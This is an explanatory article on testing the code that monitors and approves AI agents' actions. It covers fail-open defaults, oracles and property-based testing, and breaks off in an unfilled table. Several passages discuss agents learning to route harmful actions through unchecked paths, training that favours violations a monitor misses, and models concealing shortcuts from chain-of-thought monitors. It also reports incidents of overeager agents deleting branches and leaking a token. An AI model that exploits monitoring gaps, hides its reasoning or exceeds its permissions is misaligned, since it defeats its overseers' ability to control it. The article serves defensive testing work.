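# Fuzzing the code that monitors and approves AI agents

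## What is the code that monitors and approves an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or paying out money. The model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text, works out which action the model proposes, and carries it out with a tool, which is any function or service the software can call on the model's behalf. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, uses the term "harness" for everything in an agent except the model.

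The model can act only through the harness, so operators can put checks there. A control protocol is the set of rules by which monitors, permission checks and people oversee an AI agent that may act against its operator's wishes. Control code is the software that carries out those rules. It intercepts proposed actions, gets a decision on each, and applies and records that decision. Most of it is conventional code, such as parsers, comparisons, queues and database writes, and it can have bugs even when the model and the monitor behave as intended.

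*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues for checking actions at this boundary rather than inside the model. Nobody can predict a model's decisions with certainty, and instructions hidden in a customer's message or a tool's output can redirect them. The post recommends treating the model as untrusted and authorising each tool call at the point where the model's text becomes an action.

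A small example makes the parts easier to see. An online shop runs an assistant that talks to customers and can call a refund tool. The shop sets these rules:

- The assistant may refund up to $500 by itself, and exactly $500 counts as within the limit.
- A larger refund needs a person's approval of that order and that amount.
- The system logs every decision.
- If the system cannot obtain a decision, it refuses the refund.

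### From the model's output to the refund

Suppose a customer sends back a television, and the model proposes to refund $740 on order 1182. The model outputs structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here an order number and an amount. The harness parses this into values that a program can compare, which involves choices. For example, Hermes, a Nous Research agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, repairs arguments of the wrong type, so that the text "42" becomes the number 42. If the shop's harness does something similar, the check and the refund tool must both use the repaired amount, or the shop could approve one amount and refund another.

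The next part is an interception point, where the control code can stop an action and check it before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one immediately before each tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, an event fires and a filter compares the tool's name with a pattern. If they match, Claude Code passes the proposed call to a hook, a user-supplied program that can deny it. If they don't match, the hook never runs, so the filter is also part of the check.

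*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that works at a lower level, intercepting an agent's system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the core of the operating system. The operating system does not execute a call until the check has finished, so a denied operation never takes effect. The check also covers operations inside a tool, which may be harmful even when the tool looks harmless from outside. For the shop, intercepting the call to the refund tool is enough, provided the assistant has no other route to the payment service.

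The control code then sends the proposed action to a decision point, the component that receives it and answers allow or deny. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on another harness, writes this step as a function with a further possible answer:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments, Σ for the state of the running system and P for the policy in force. PROMPT means that a person must confirm. Under the shop's rules, a $740 refund should get PROMPT and a $500 refund should get ALLOW. The same refund can get a different answer when the policy or the state changes, so anyone testing the function has to control those as well as the refund.

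Many systems add a monitor at this step, usually a model or classifier that scores an action for danger. Other code then has to turn the score into a decision. An example rule in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* forbids a request when a content filter reports violence with a confidence above 0.7. The accuracy of that score depends on the filter, but the control code still has to refuse a request that scores 0.71.

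A person's approval can take minutes or hours, and the software has to hold the action until then. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one way to do this. The system saves the complete call (the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment), sends a request to the approver and suspends that chain of work, though the agent may continue with other tasks. When the approver agrees, the system reloads and runs the saved call, so the parameters cannot change between the request and the execution. In the shop, the saved call ties the approval to order 1182 and to $740. Code that recorded only "refund approved" and looked up the amount again would not satisfy the shop's rule.

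Even a correct decision has no effect until code enforces it. In AWS's service, a policy engine computes the decision, and a gateway then allows or denies the action. In LOG_ONLY mode, the gateway records the decision but doesn't enforce it. Operators can use this mode to test rules on real traffic, but a refund can then go through even though the gateway logged a correct decision to deny it.

Finally, the code records what happened. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists the events that the engine stores: a request when it authorises an action, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the engine denies the action or the tool fails. Later decisions can depend on these records. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. This is nearly the same as the shop's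 rule for large refunds. Such a rule makes the log part of the check, so a mistake in recording an approval can cause a mistake in a later decision.

### Where this code sits in current products

The AWS service in these examples is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Its gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, is the interception point, and its policy engine is the decision point. The engine has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, AWS's language for permissions, and AWS automatically checks the rules for contradictions when administrators attach them.

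AWS has been moving more of the control protocol into this engine. Since June 2026, rules can use the results of AWS's content filters (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026), so approval can depend directly on a monitor's output. Rules about sequences came next. Cedar considers one request at a time, and an extension called Dogwood lets it express requirements such as "get approval before acting" (InfoQ, August 2026). These checks apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway, so they don't cover tools the agent can reach another way.

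Coding agents mostly keep their control code in the program that runs on the developer's machine. Ten of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied are coding agents, and the other, OpenClaw, is a gateway for personal assistants. The study divides a harness into seven subsystems. One of them, safety and permissions, decides which actions run, which need approval first and which are forbidden. The size of this subsystem varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline with a core of about 100 lines, has limits on steps, cost and time and an optional confirmation mode. Hermes has a single approval module of 3,200 lines but lacks an append-only audit log, a record that the software can add to but not rewrite.

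The systems also differ in what happens by default, or when an answer fails to arrive:

| System | How it decides | Default, or behaviour without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed rules and hooks, then a model that reviews commands needing approval | Refuses if the reviewing model times out or returns malformed output |
| OpenHands | Several risk analysers, of which the most severe rating wins | Counts a broken analyser as a rating of HIGH |
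| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Rules, then a classifier, then a person | Denies actions that would need a prompt when a background sub-agent proposes them |
| OpenCode | Pattern rules applied to the parsed command | Allows most actions inside the project; rejects requests for approval when it runs without a user |
| Pi | No built-in permission check, though extensions can add one | Runs its built-in tools without asking |

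Some permissive entries are deliberate. Pi has no built-in sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can access, because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Codex, by contrast, lets rule writers attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and checks them when it loads the file.

Barbaste and colleagues read source code, and their copy of Claude Code's was a March 2026 snapshot that may differ from the shipping product. Reading the code can show that Codex has a branch for handling timeouts, but a test is needed to show that a timeout in the running program reaches that branch and stops the command.

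### Three ways to fail

A shop can wrongly send out a $740 refund for quite different reasons, which need different repairs, even though the loss looks the same in its accounts.

The model may propose something harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives cases from an internal incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. In the shop, the equivalent is an assistant that offers $740 for a $74 kettle.

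The monitor or the person may also misjudge the proposal. In the same article, Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real overeager actions, and the check let about nine (17%) through. People can do much worse, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports. In that study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary work. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with people approving them without much scrutiny.

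Finally, the control code may not carry out the check as designed. The outcome can then be wrong even if the model proposed something reasonable and the monitor scored it correctly. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts less than 500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error only blocks a valid refund, but an equally small error in the other direction would pay out money that the requirement doesn't allow.

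Settings can produce the same kind of failure. AWS's service documentation gives enforcement as the default when an operator connects a policy engine to a gateway. AWS's experimental library for setting up the same connection from code defaults to LOG_ONLY. Starting in a trial mode is sensible, but a team that expects enforcement will have a gateway that correctly identifies which actions to deny, logs the denials, and lets the actions through, which a better model or monitor would not fix.

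### When no decision arrives

Decision points are often separate services, which can go down. A monitor can also time out, a human approver can be unavailable, or a reply can arrive in a form that the control code cannot read. Control code is fail-open if it lets an action proceed when it cannot get a decision, and fail-closed if it refuses the action. The shop's last rule makes its refund system fail-closed.

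The gateway in Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a commercial product, is fail-closed in this sense. If it cannot complete an evaluation, it rejects the request with an error. Claude Code's hooks have worked the other way. According to an independent guide, claude.nagdy.me, a failed hook does not stop the action on most events, though a newer setting lets the user choose to block it instead. Some hooks only tidy up formatting, and a developer would not want work to halt because one of them crashed. But if a hook that guards a payment crashes, the same default lets the payment go through.

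Failing closed also hurts customers with good claims, who get no refunds while the approval service is down. Staff then need to know whether the shop refused a refund on its merits or never reached a decision. AWS's *Errors* assigns status code 403 to a denial by the policy engine and 500 to an internal fault. Code that receives these responses must withhold payment in both cases but log them differently.

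### Ways of testing it

To test this code, an engineer needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a result is correct. For a $740 refund with no approval, the result is correct if no money moves and the log records a refusal. A stub, which is a simple stand-in for a component, also helps. For example, a stub monitor that always returns the same score lets the test run without a real model.

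Several established techniques build on these. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. Grammar-based fuzzing builds the inputs from a description of the valid format, so they get past the parser and reach the check behind it. Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should give the same result, and the engineer examines every difference. Mutation testing adds small faults to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", to see whether the existing tests detect them. Fault injection breaks a component on purpose, for example by making the approval service time out, to see whether the shop's system still refuses the refund.

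## Why test this code separately from the model?

A better monitor can't help with a harmful action that the control code never sends it, or with a denial that the code ignores.

Let u be the share of harmful actions on which the code fails to apply the check, and let m be the share that the monitor misses among the actions it does check. The share that gets through is

u + (1 − u)m

Suppose u is 1% and m is 5%. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, 100 get through unchecked. The monitor checks the other 9,900 and misses 495, so 595 get through, or 5.95%. The team then builds a better monitor that misses only 0.5%. It lets through about 50 of the 9,900, and the total falls to about 150, or 1.5%. The total has fallen only fourfold, although the monitor's miss rate fell tenfold. Two thirds of the remaining failures are the 100 actions that the code let through unchecked, which even a perfect monitor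 would not stop.

| Code fails to check (u) | Monitor misses (m) | Total that gets through | Part of the total due to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 17.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 17% |

The first row uses the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured when it tried its automated check on real overeager actions. On those numbers, misjudgement by the model is a larger risk than faults in the code. Removing every fault from the code would lower the total only from 17.8% to 17%, so a team in that position should probably spend most of its effort on the monitor.

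But the 1% is an assumption, and a single fault can make u far larger. If an operator leaves a gateway in a trial mode that logs denials without enforcing them, u is 100% and every harmful action gets through, however good the monitor is. When both rates are small, cutting u by a percentage point lowers the total by almost as much as cutting m by one, and it may take less work. Correcting a comparison in the code may take an afternoon, whereas a better monitor may need new training data and a new evaluation.

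### When an agent can find the fault

The formula is exact if m is the miss rate among the actions the code checks. Teams usually measure m by feeding test actions directly to the monitor. Using that figure assumes that the code is equally likely to skip actions the monitor would miss and actions the monitor would catch.

Small departures from independence hardly change the total. It ranges from the larger of u and m, when the two failures overlap as much as possible, to u + m, when they never fall on the same action. With u at 1% and m at 0.5%, the total is between 1% and 1.5%.

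The bigger problem is that u may not stay at 1%. A team would normally estimate it from ordinary traffic or random tests, where actions hit the fault by chance. But an agent might learn, through rewards in training or trial and error during a task, which actions go unchecked. It can then pick those actions when it does something harmful. If it does so half the time, u and the total both rise to about 50% without any change to the code, even with the monitor that misses only 0.5%.

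*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to expect training to push agents toward violations that the monitor misses. In its scenarios, an agent earns reward for completing its task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Breaking a rule raises the agent's expected reward whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a code fault lets an action skip the monitor, the chance of detection is zero, so the agent gains from any violation that brings extra reward. Because this is an analysis of incentives and not an experiment, it doesn't show how quickly a real agent would find a particular fault.

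The online essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that control protocols are "roughly only as effective as their weakest point". It warns that a capable model might exploit a small share of traffic that a company accidentally leaves unmonitored, though it reports no case of a model doing so. If that is right, a fault's frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its importance, so the team has to search for even rare faults.

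### How common such faults are

Three studies from 2026 count bugs in agents and in agent frameworks, the reusable software that developers build agents on. None counts bugs in control code separately, but they indicate how the surrounding software fails.

The largest study, *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), collected 15,822 issue reports from the public repositories of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, and kept 5,669 as bug reports after five engineers had read the candidates. It then compared 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few, with an earlier sample from deep learning frameworks, the libraries that developers use to train neural networks. In the deep learning sample, 51.4% of the bugs caused a crash. In the agent frameworks only 5.5% did, while 76% produced incorrect behaviour, such as a wrong or missing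 result. Somebody would notice if a refund check crashed, but a check with the more common kind of bug would keep running and return wrong answers.

Wrong configuration was the most common single cause, at 18.9%. Misuse of programming interfaces and incompatible changes to them together made up another 25.6%, and many of the rest arose where the model's output meets the surrounding code. Faults in monitoring and tracing accounted for 3.8%.

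These figures include failures that users caused by misconfiguring a framework, so not all of the failures come from mistakes in the frameworks' own code. Zhu and colleagues also excluded security advisories that described a flaw without an observed failure. This rule is sensible for a study of ordinary bugs, but it probably removes some of the reports that matter most for permission checks.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks and identifies three kinds of symptom that earlier studies had not reported. The first is an unexpected execution sequence, in which steps run in the wrong order. For example, the online shop could pay a refund before asking for approval. The second is that the framework ignores a user's configuration, so the shop's $500 limit could have no effect. The third is an incomplete or incorrect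 trace, the record of what an agent did, so a refusal could be missing from the log.

In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in agents built on such frameworks by labelling 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. These include missing guard conditions, which largely make up a permission check. The most common root cause on GitHub, at 34.4%, was incorrectly written control flow, such as a condition that tests the wrong variable.

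Islam and colleagues found crashes in 60.6% of their Stack Overflow sample and 47% of their GitHub sample, much higher shares than Zhu and colleagues found. The samples may explain much of the difference. Developers often go to Stack Overflow when an error message stops them, and they have less reason to post about a fault that produces no message. For the same reason, silent failures may be more common in practice than the 1.6% found in the Stack Overflow sample.

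No study of this kind can supply a value for u, because it counts reports and nobody knows how many actions the same software handled correctly. Permission code is probably not an exception to the general pattern. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) takes its examples from the permission code of four agent frameworks. It calls the correctness of such modules critical to the security of the whole system and mentions that AI wrote some of them. The most direct evidence is in *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), which ran differential tests on eight coding agents and found that all eight had approval checks that allowed what policy forbade.

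### When training reaches the written reasoning

Faults in surrounding software can also make a monitor less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. Developers who want to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring avoid rewarding or penalising its content, because the model may otherwise learn to leave things out.

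Google has estimated the size of this effect from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The measurements cover shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

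Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first one. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

This result is about training, not permission checks, but it is relevant to the calculation because a monitor that relies on written reasoning will miss more when the reasoning mentions less. If a bug in training code accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation, m would rise. A team that looked only at the monitor's results might try to retrain the monitor instead of fixing the code that decides which text the reward calculation receives.

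Anthropic has had accidents of this kind. According to the essay on Anthropic's training, an error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. It is unclear how much harm the error did. One commenter argued that nothing in the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, would have made the reward depend on the reasoning. Another replied that a model grading the work could easily have lowered the score when the reasoning stated an intention to cheat.

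The essay suggests two ways to catch such errors. One is to read 100 random samples of what the reward calculation received. If 8% of samples contain the error, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is above 99.9%. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the chance that 100 samples would include it is at most 1%. The second way is to have a program take a recorded episode, change only the reasoning and recalculate the reward. The reward should stay the same apart from any random variation, so a larger change reveals an error. This method suits rare errors better because it can run on a large scale, and nobody has to judge whether the model behaved well.

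### Testing with a real model and with a stub

Companies already red-team their agents, meaning they attack them on purpose to find weaknesses. Those attacks run through the real control code, so it is fair to ask what separate tests would add.

The code needs its own tests largely because red-teaming often doesn't reach it. Suppose a tester tries to talk the shop's assistant into an unapproved refund of $740. If the model declines, the tester doesn't learn whether the code would have stopped the payment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for specifying and governing agents in companies, requires approval gates to hold even if the model follows instructions hidden in the content it reads. To test that requirement, an engineer needs a model that misbehaves on demand, such as a stub that always proposes the $740 refund. The result still applies when the shop switches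 models.

Testing the code separately also makes it practical to run enough tests to find rare faults. A tester needs about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a share p of them. For a fault that affects one proposal in 10,000, that is 30,000 proposals. Suppose that a session with a real model takes a minute and costs ten cents, and that the model makes the harmful proposal in one session out of 20. The tester then needs 600,000 sessions, which take 10,000 hours and cost $60,000. If a test with a stub in place of the model takes a millisecond, 30,000 tests take half a minute. These prices and speeds are illustrative, but they could be off by a factor of a hundred without changing the conclusion.

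Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, based on experience at BMW and AWS. They argue that tests of a whole agent from the user's point of view are easy to write but slow, expensive and hard to automate, and don't show what caused a failure. Even getting an agent to call a particular tool can take repeated attempts. They instead replace the model with a stand-in that gives fixed responses, record each step the agent takes, and automatically compare those steps with the expected ones. A company can run such tests after every change to the code and block a release that fails. Their evidence is a set of case studies in which they found the causes of failures faster.

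| | Red-teaming the whole agent | Testing the control code with a stub |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | A session with a real model, and often a person or another model to judge the outcome | A function call, or a short exchange between programs |
| Practical number of runs | Hundreds or thousands | Millions |
| Repeatability | The same prompt can lead to a different action | The same input gives the same result, provided the test also fixes the clock and the order of events |
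| What a failure reveals | A harmful action went ahead, because of the model, the monitor or the code | The input that the code handled wrongly, and usually the component at fault |
| What it leaves open | Whether the code would stop proposals that the model never made | Whether the model would make the proposal, and whether a real monitor would recognise it |

Finding the cause of a failure is hard outside safety testing too. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, lists separating the model's contribution from the surrounding system's as a central unsolved problem in measuring them. It recommends experiments that change one part while keeping the task and conditions fixed. Replacing the model with a stub is a simple version of this. If the stub monitor returns "deny" and an unapproved refund still goes through, the monitor can't be the cause.

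Some fuzzers for agents also work through the model, so "fuzzing" doesn't always mean testing the code separately. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) varies text that an agent might read from an outside source, records which tools the agent then calls and in what order, and builds further tests on the variants that lead to a new sequence. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks through hidden instructions, it was 33% more effective than a baseline without this feedback.

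Conventional fuzzers favour inputs that reach new branches in a program's code. *VeriGrey* argues that branches are a poor guide to an agent's behaviour, since an agent can run the same code when it reads a file and when it overwrites one. Branches matter much more in control code, which has to take a different branch to pay a refund than to hold it for approval. *VeriGrey* is therefore useful for testing whether a model will follow planted instructions, but a shop that wanted to know whether its refund check compares the right amounts would need a different tool.

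Red-teaming still finds problems that tests with a stub can't. A real model may reach the payment service through a tool that nobody thought to connect to the gateway, and a test of the gateway alone would never include that route. If the stub always returns a score between 0 and 1, the test also won't show how the code handles the long apology that a real monitor sometimes sends instead.

### Why a few hand-written tests are not enough

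Most software teams already write unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a chosen input and check that the result is what the developer expects. Unit tests are the right place to start with control code, and a team that has none will probably learn more from writing a dozen than from setting up a fuzzer.

Hand-written tests cover only the cases a developer thinks of. The AWS example rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, but tests with refunds of $400 and $740 would both pass. Only a test at $500 exposes the error, and a developer who misread the requirement when writing the rule may well misread it again when writing the test.

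Unit tests also tend to examine each component alone, but control code can fail even when each component works correctly by itself. The shop's check and its refund tool may each pass their own tests and still use different amounts for the same refund, so they need to be tested together.

The number of cases grows quickly once components interact. For the shop, a tester might try ten amounts around the limits. The approval could be missing, correct, for the wrong amount or for another order. The decision point could return allow, return deny or not respond, and the gateway could be in enforcing or trial mode. This gives 10 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 combinations for a single tool, without counting variations in timing or two refunds on the same order. Few developers would write all of these by hand, but a program can generate them instantly. Working out the correct result for each one takes more thought,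 because generating a refund request doesn't determine whether the shop should pay it.

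## How can a test tell that an approval decision was wrong?

Fuzzers usually avoid this question by looking for crashes. A crash is a mistake in almost any program, so the fuzzer needs no information about what the program is for. But a refund system that wrongly pays out $740 returns a valid response instead of crashing, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes counts the run as a success.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of research up to 2012, uses the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a case similar to the shop's. The testers could generate inputs that made medical rules return different results, but had no automatic way to know whether a rule should pass, fail, give a warning or not apply.

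Ordinary use doesn't reliably expose permission errors either. Shen (2023) points out in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* that a system that grants too much access behaves normally and nobody complains. Capital One, a bank, discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the configuration error that led to it.

### Oracles for a refund

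The simplest oracle is a written expectation, which pairs one request with its correct outcome, as a unit test does. Written expectations are easy to check and defend, but they cover only the cases somebody has listed.

A property is a statement that must hold for every request. For the shop, one property is that every payment over $500 has an approval for the same order and amount. A program can check this on millions of generated requests without working out the full correct result for each. However, a system that never paid anybody would also satisfy it. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, where a test that checks only whether a list is in order passes a sorting function that loses some of the items.

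Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the results of different runs. Barr and colleagues illustrate it with a program that computes eˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, which the tester can check without knowing the correct value of either. In the shop, adding a gift-wrapping preference to a refund request should not change the decision. Without an approval, raising only the amount should never turn a refusal into a payment. Both relations would still hold if somebody had mistyped the limit as $5,000, because the code would apply the same wrong limit in every run. The tester also has to judge which fields are irrelevant to the decision. A customer's message, for example, might properly affect a monitor that looks for fraud.

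A second implementation can supply the expected answer too, though it cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

The last oracle compares the agent's request, the decision point's response, the payment service's action and the log entry. The order and amount should match in all four, and money should move only if the response was "allow". This catches a payment of $470 after a decision about $740, but not a bad decision that the rest of the code carries out and logs correctly.

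This comparison needs a stand-in payment service that records every call. Without one, the test may not be able to observe the behaviour it should check. Naziri and colleagues had this problem with cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. One test had to exceed a cronie limit to reveal how cronie had read a line of its configuration.

Suppose the shop has three written cases: $400 without approval, $740 without approval, and $740 with the right approval. Each checks only whether money moves. The shop also has the property about payments over $500, the gift-wrapping relation and the comparison of records. They would catch different faults:

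| Fault in the shop's code | Written cases | Property | Relation | Comparison of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every refund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accepts an approval for the right order but the wrong amount | No | Yes | No | No |
| Refuses any request with a gift-wrapping preference | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leaves refusals out of the log | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pays after a refusal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
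| Refuses a refund of exactly $500 | No | No | No | No |

The last fault is the one in AWS's example rule, and none of the four detects it. A second property, that the shop pays every valid refund up to and including $500, would catch it, but only if the test generates a refund of exactly $500.

### Property-based testing

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool that automatically tests properties of programs written in Haskell. The programmer writes a property, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, as a short function that returns true or false. The tool runs this function on 100 random inputs by default and reports any input that makes it false. Programmers have since reimplemented QuickCheck for around 40 languages.

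In the notation of Naziri and colleagues, a property-based test approximates the statement

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, f(x) is the program's output, and P is the property. For the shop, x would contain the refund request and the approvals on file, and f(x) would be the payment, if any. Testing tries only some of the inputs in X, so a property can pass every test and still be false.

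The tool's choice of samples affects how thoroughly it tests the code. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list, and it passed all 100 tests. But 43 of those tests used an empty list, and in a similar run only 19 used a list with more than one item. QuickCheck had generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones, which removed most of the longer lists. Claessen and Hughes recommend writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

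The shop would have the same problem. A random approval almost never matches a random refund, so nearly every test above $500 would exercise the refusal rather than the payment. If the generator picks amounts evenly between one cent and $1,000, only one in 100,000 is exactly $500, and a run of 100 tests has a 0.1% chance of including it. A better generator would often pick amounts near the limit. It would also copy the refund's details into the approval, then change one of them in some of the tests.

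When a test fails, a person may still have to decide whether the code or the property is wrong. Hypothesis, a Python tool for property-based testing, shrinks the failing input to a smaller one that still fails. A refund with 20 items and a long message might shrink to a single item at $500.01, which is much easier to judge.

Finding good properties takes knowledge of the program, and language models can now do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote and ran such tests on 100 Python packages. The agent produced 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-scoring reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs.

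The two reviewers agreed only weakly at first, scoring 0.31 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So it can be hard to say whether behaviour is wrong even with a failing example at hand, often because nobody has written down what the code was meant to do. In one case the agent reported that an object didn't behave like a Python dictionary, although its name and code suggested that it should. The maintainer had already explained that the difference was deliberate.

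Naziri and colleagues later tried the same agent, with newer models, on ten programs including databases and compilers. They filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three. Most of the tests (78%) checked a property stated in the documentation, which suggests that clear written rules make this work easier. Because the shop states that "exactly $500 counts as within the limit," for example, a model doesn't have to guess how to treat that amount.

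### Automatic oracles for access control

Wrong decisions are easier to detect in permission systems, because their rules are often written in a formal language. A program can then calculate the expected decision from the rules and compare it with the decision that the decision point returns.

*An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems* (Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues, 2018) presents XACMET, a test oracle for policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. XACMET lists the possible paths through a policy, each with its decision. For each request, it finds the first path that fits and uses that path's decision as the expected answer. For example, a policy might have one rule that permits and one that denies, with denials taking priority. The expected answer is then "deny" if the denying rule applies, "permit" if only the permitting rule applies, and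 "not applicable" if neither does.

XACMET gave the expected answer on all 98 official XACML tests that the researchers used. On a larger set of requests, including some for real policies, it always agreed with the majority vote of three existing decision engines. The idea of using a vote as the oracle dates from 2008, but voting requires running several engines.

The evaluation covered only 17% of the official tests on combining rules, and it excluded tests in which the correct answer is an error. XACMET treats an error as "not applicable", so it can't check whether an engine reports errors correctly. Control code needs correct error reports to fail closed.

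An oracle of this kind also assumes that the policy is right, so it can find cases where the engine misapplies the policy but not errors in the policy itself. If the shop wants to allow refunds of up to and including $500 but its policy permits only amounts below $500, the oracle will count the refusal of a $500 refund as correct.

ACtests, the system presented in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025), uses the previous configuration as the reference instead. It sends the same requests to a web application before and after a change and lists those whose answer changes between "allow" and "deny". An administrator then decides whether each change was intended. If the shop lowered its limit from $500 to $300, only the outcomes for unapproved refunds above $300 and up to $500 should change, so any other difference needs an explanation.

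ACtests found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 publicly available packaged applications, and the maintainers have confirmed 54 and fixed 44. It doesn't need a formal model of the policy, which helps because few web applications use XACML, as Xiang and colleagues note. But an error that exists both before and after the change never appears in the list. In experiments with deliberately introduced changes, replaying past traffic revealed at most 80% of the effects, while generating every combination of user, action and file revealed all of them.

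### LogicHunter

Much of the software around an agent has no formal policy from which a test could calculate the right answer. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses a language model as the oracle for such code. It was tested on three popular agent frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, which are written almost entirely in Python. Bugs in Python rarely cause the memory crashes that many fuzzers look for. A Python program may stop with an ordinary error message, but that can equally mean that the test used the framework incorrectly.

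LogicHunter first has to produce useful inputs. The frameworks declare which types of value each function accepts and reject anything else, so most random inputs never reach the code behind the check. LogicHunter collects these declarations, the source code, the documentation, and examples from real projects that show how developers set up and combine the functions. A model uses this material to write a script for each function, and another model repairs scripts that don't run.

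Another model then writes variants that are valid but extreme, for example with values at the edge of the permitted range or steps in a different order. It adds assertions about what should happen, which Long and colleagues call behavioural probes. A probe might check that saving the same record twice leaves only one copy. A failed probe is only a reason to investigate, because the assertion itself may be wrong.

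LogicHunter generated about 40,000 tests, of which about 11,000 failed. It merged failures that appeared to have the same cause and removed those caused by errors in the test script, which left 3,259 failures.

To investigate such failures, the AI oracle can search the documentation, read the framework's source code and run code to test an explanation. It must complete a minimum number of rounds of investigation before giving a verdict. It then assigns the failure to one of six categories, three of which count as bugs: an internal error, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and loss or corruption of data. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate sessions all conclude that the failure is a bug.

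This process found 40 previously unknown bugs, 32 of them silent, meaning the program kept running but did the wrong thing. Developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

| Framework | New bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
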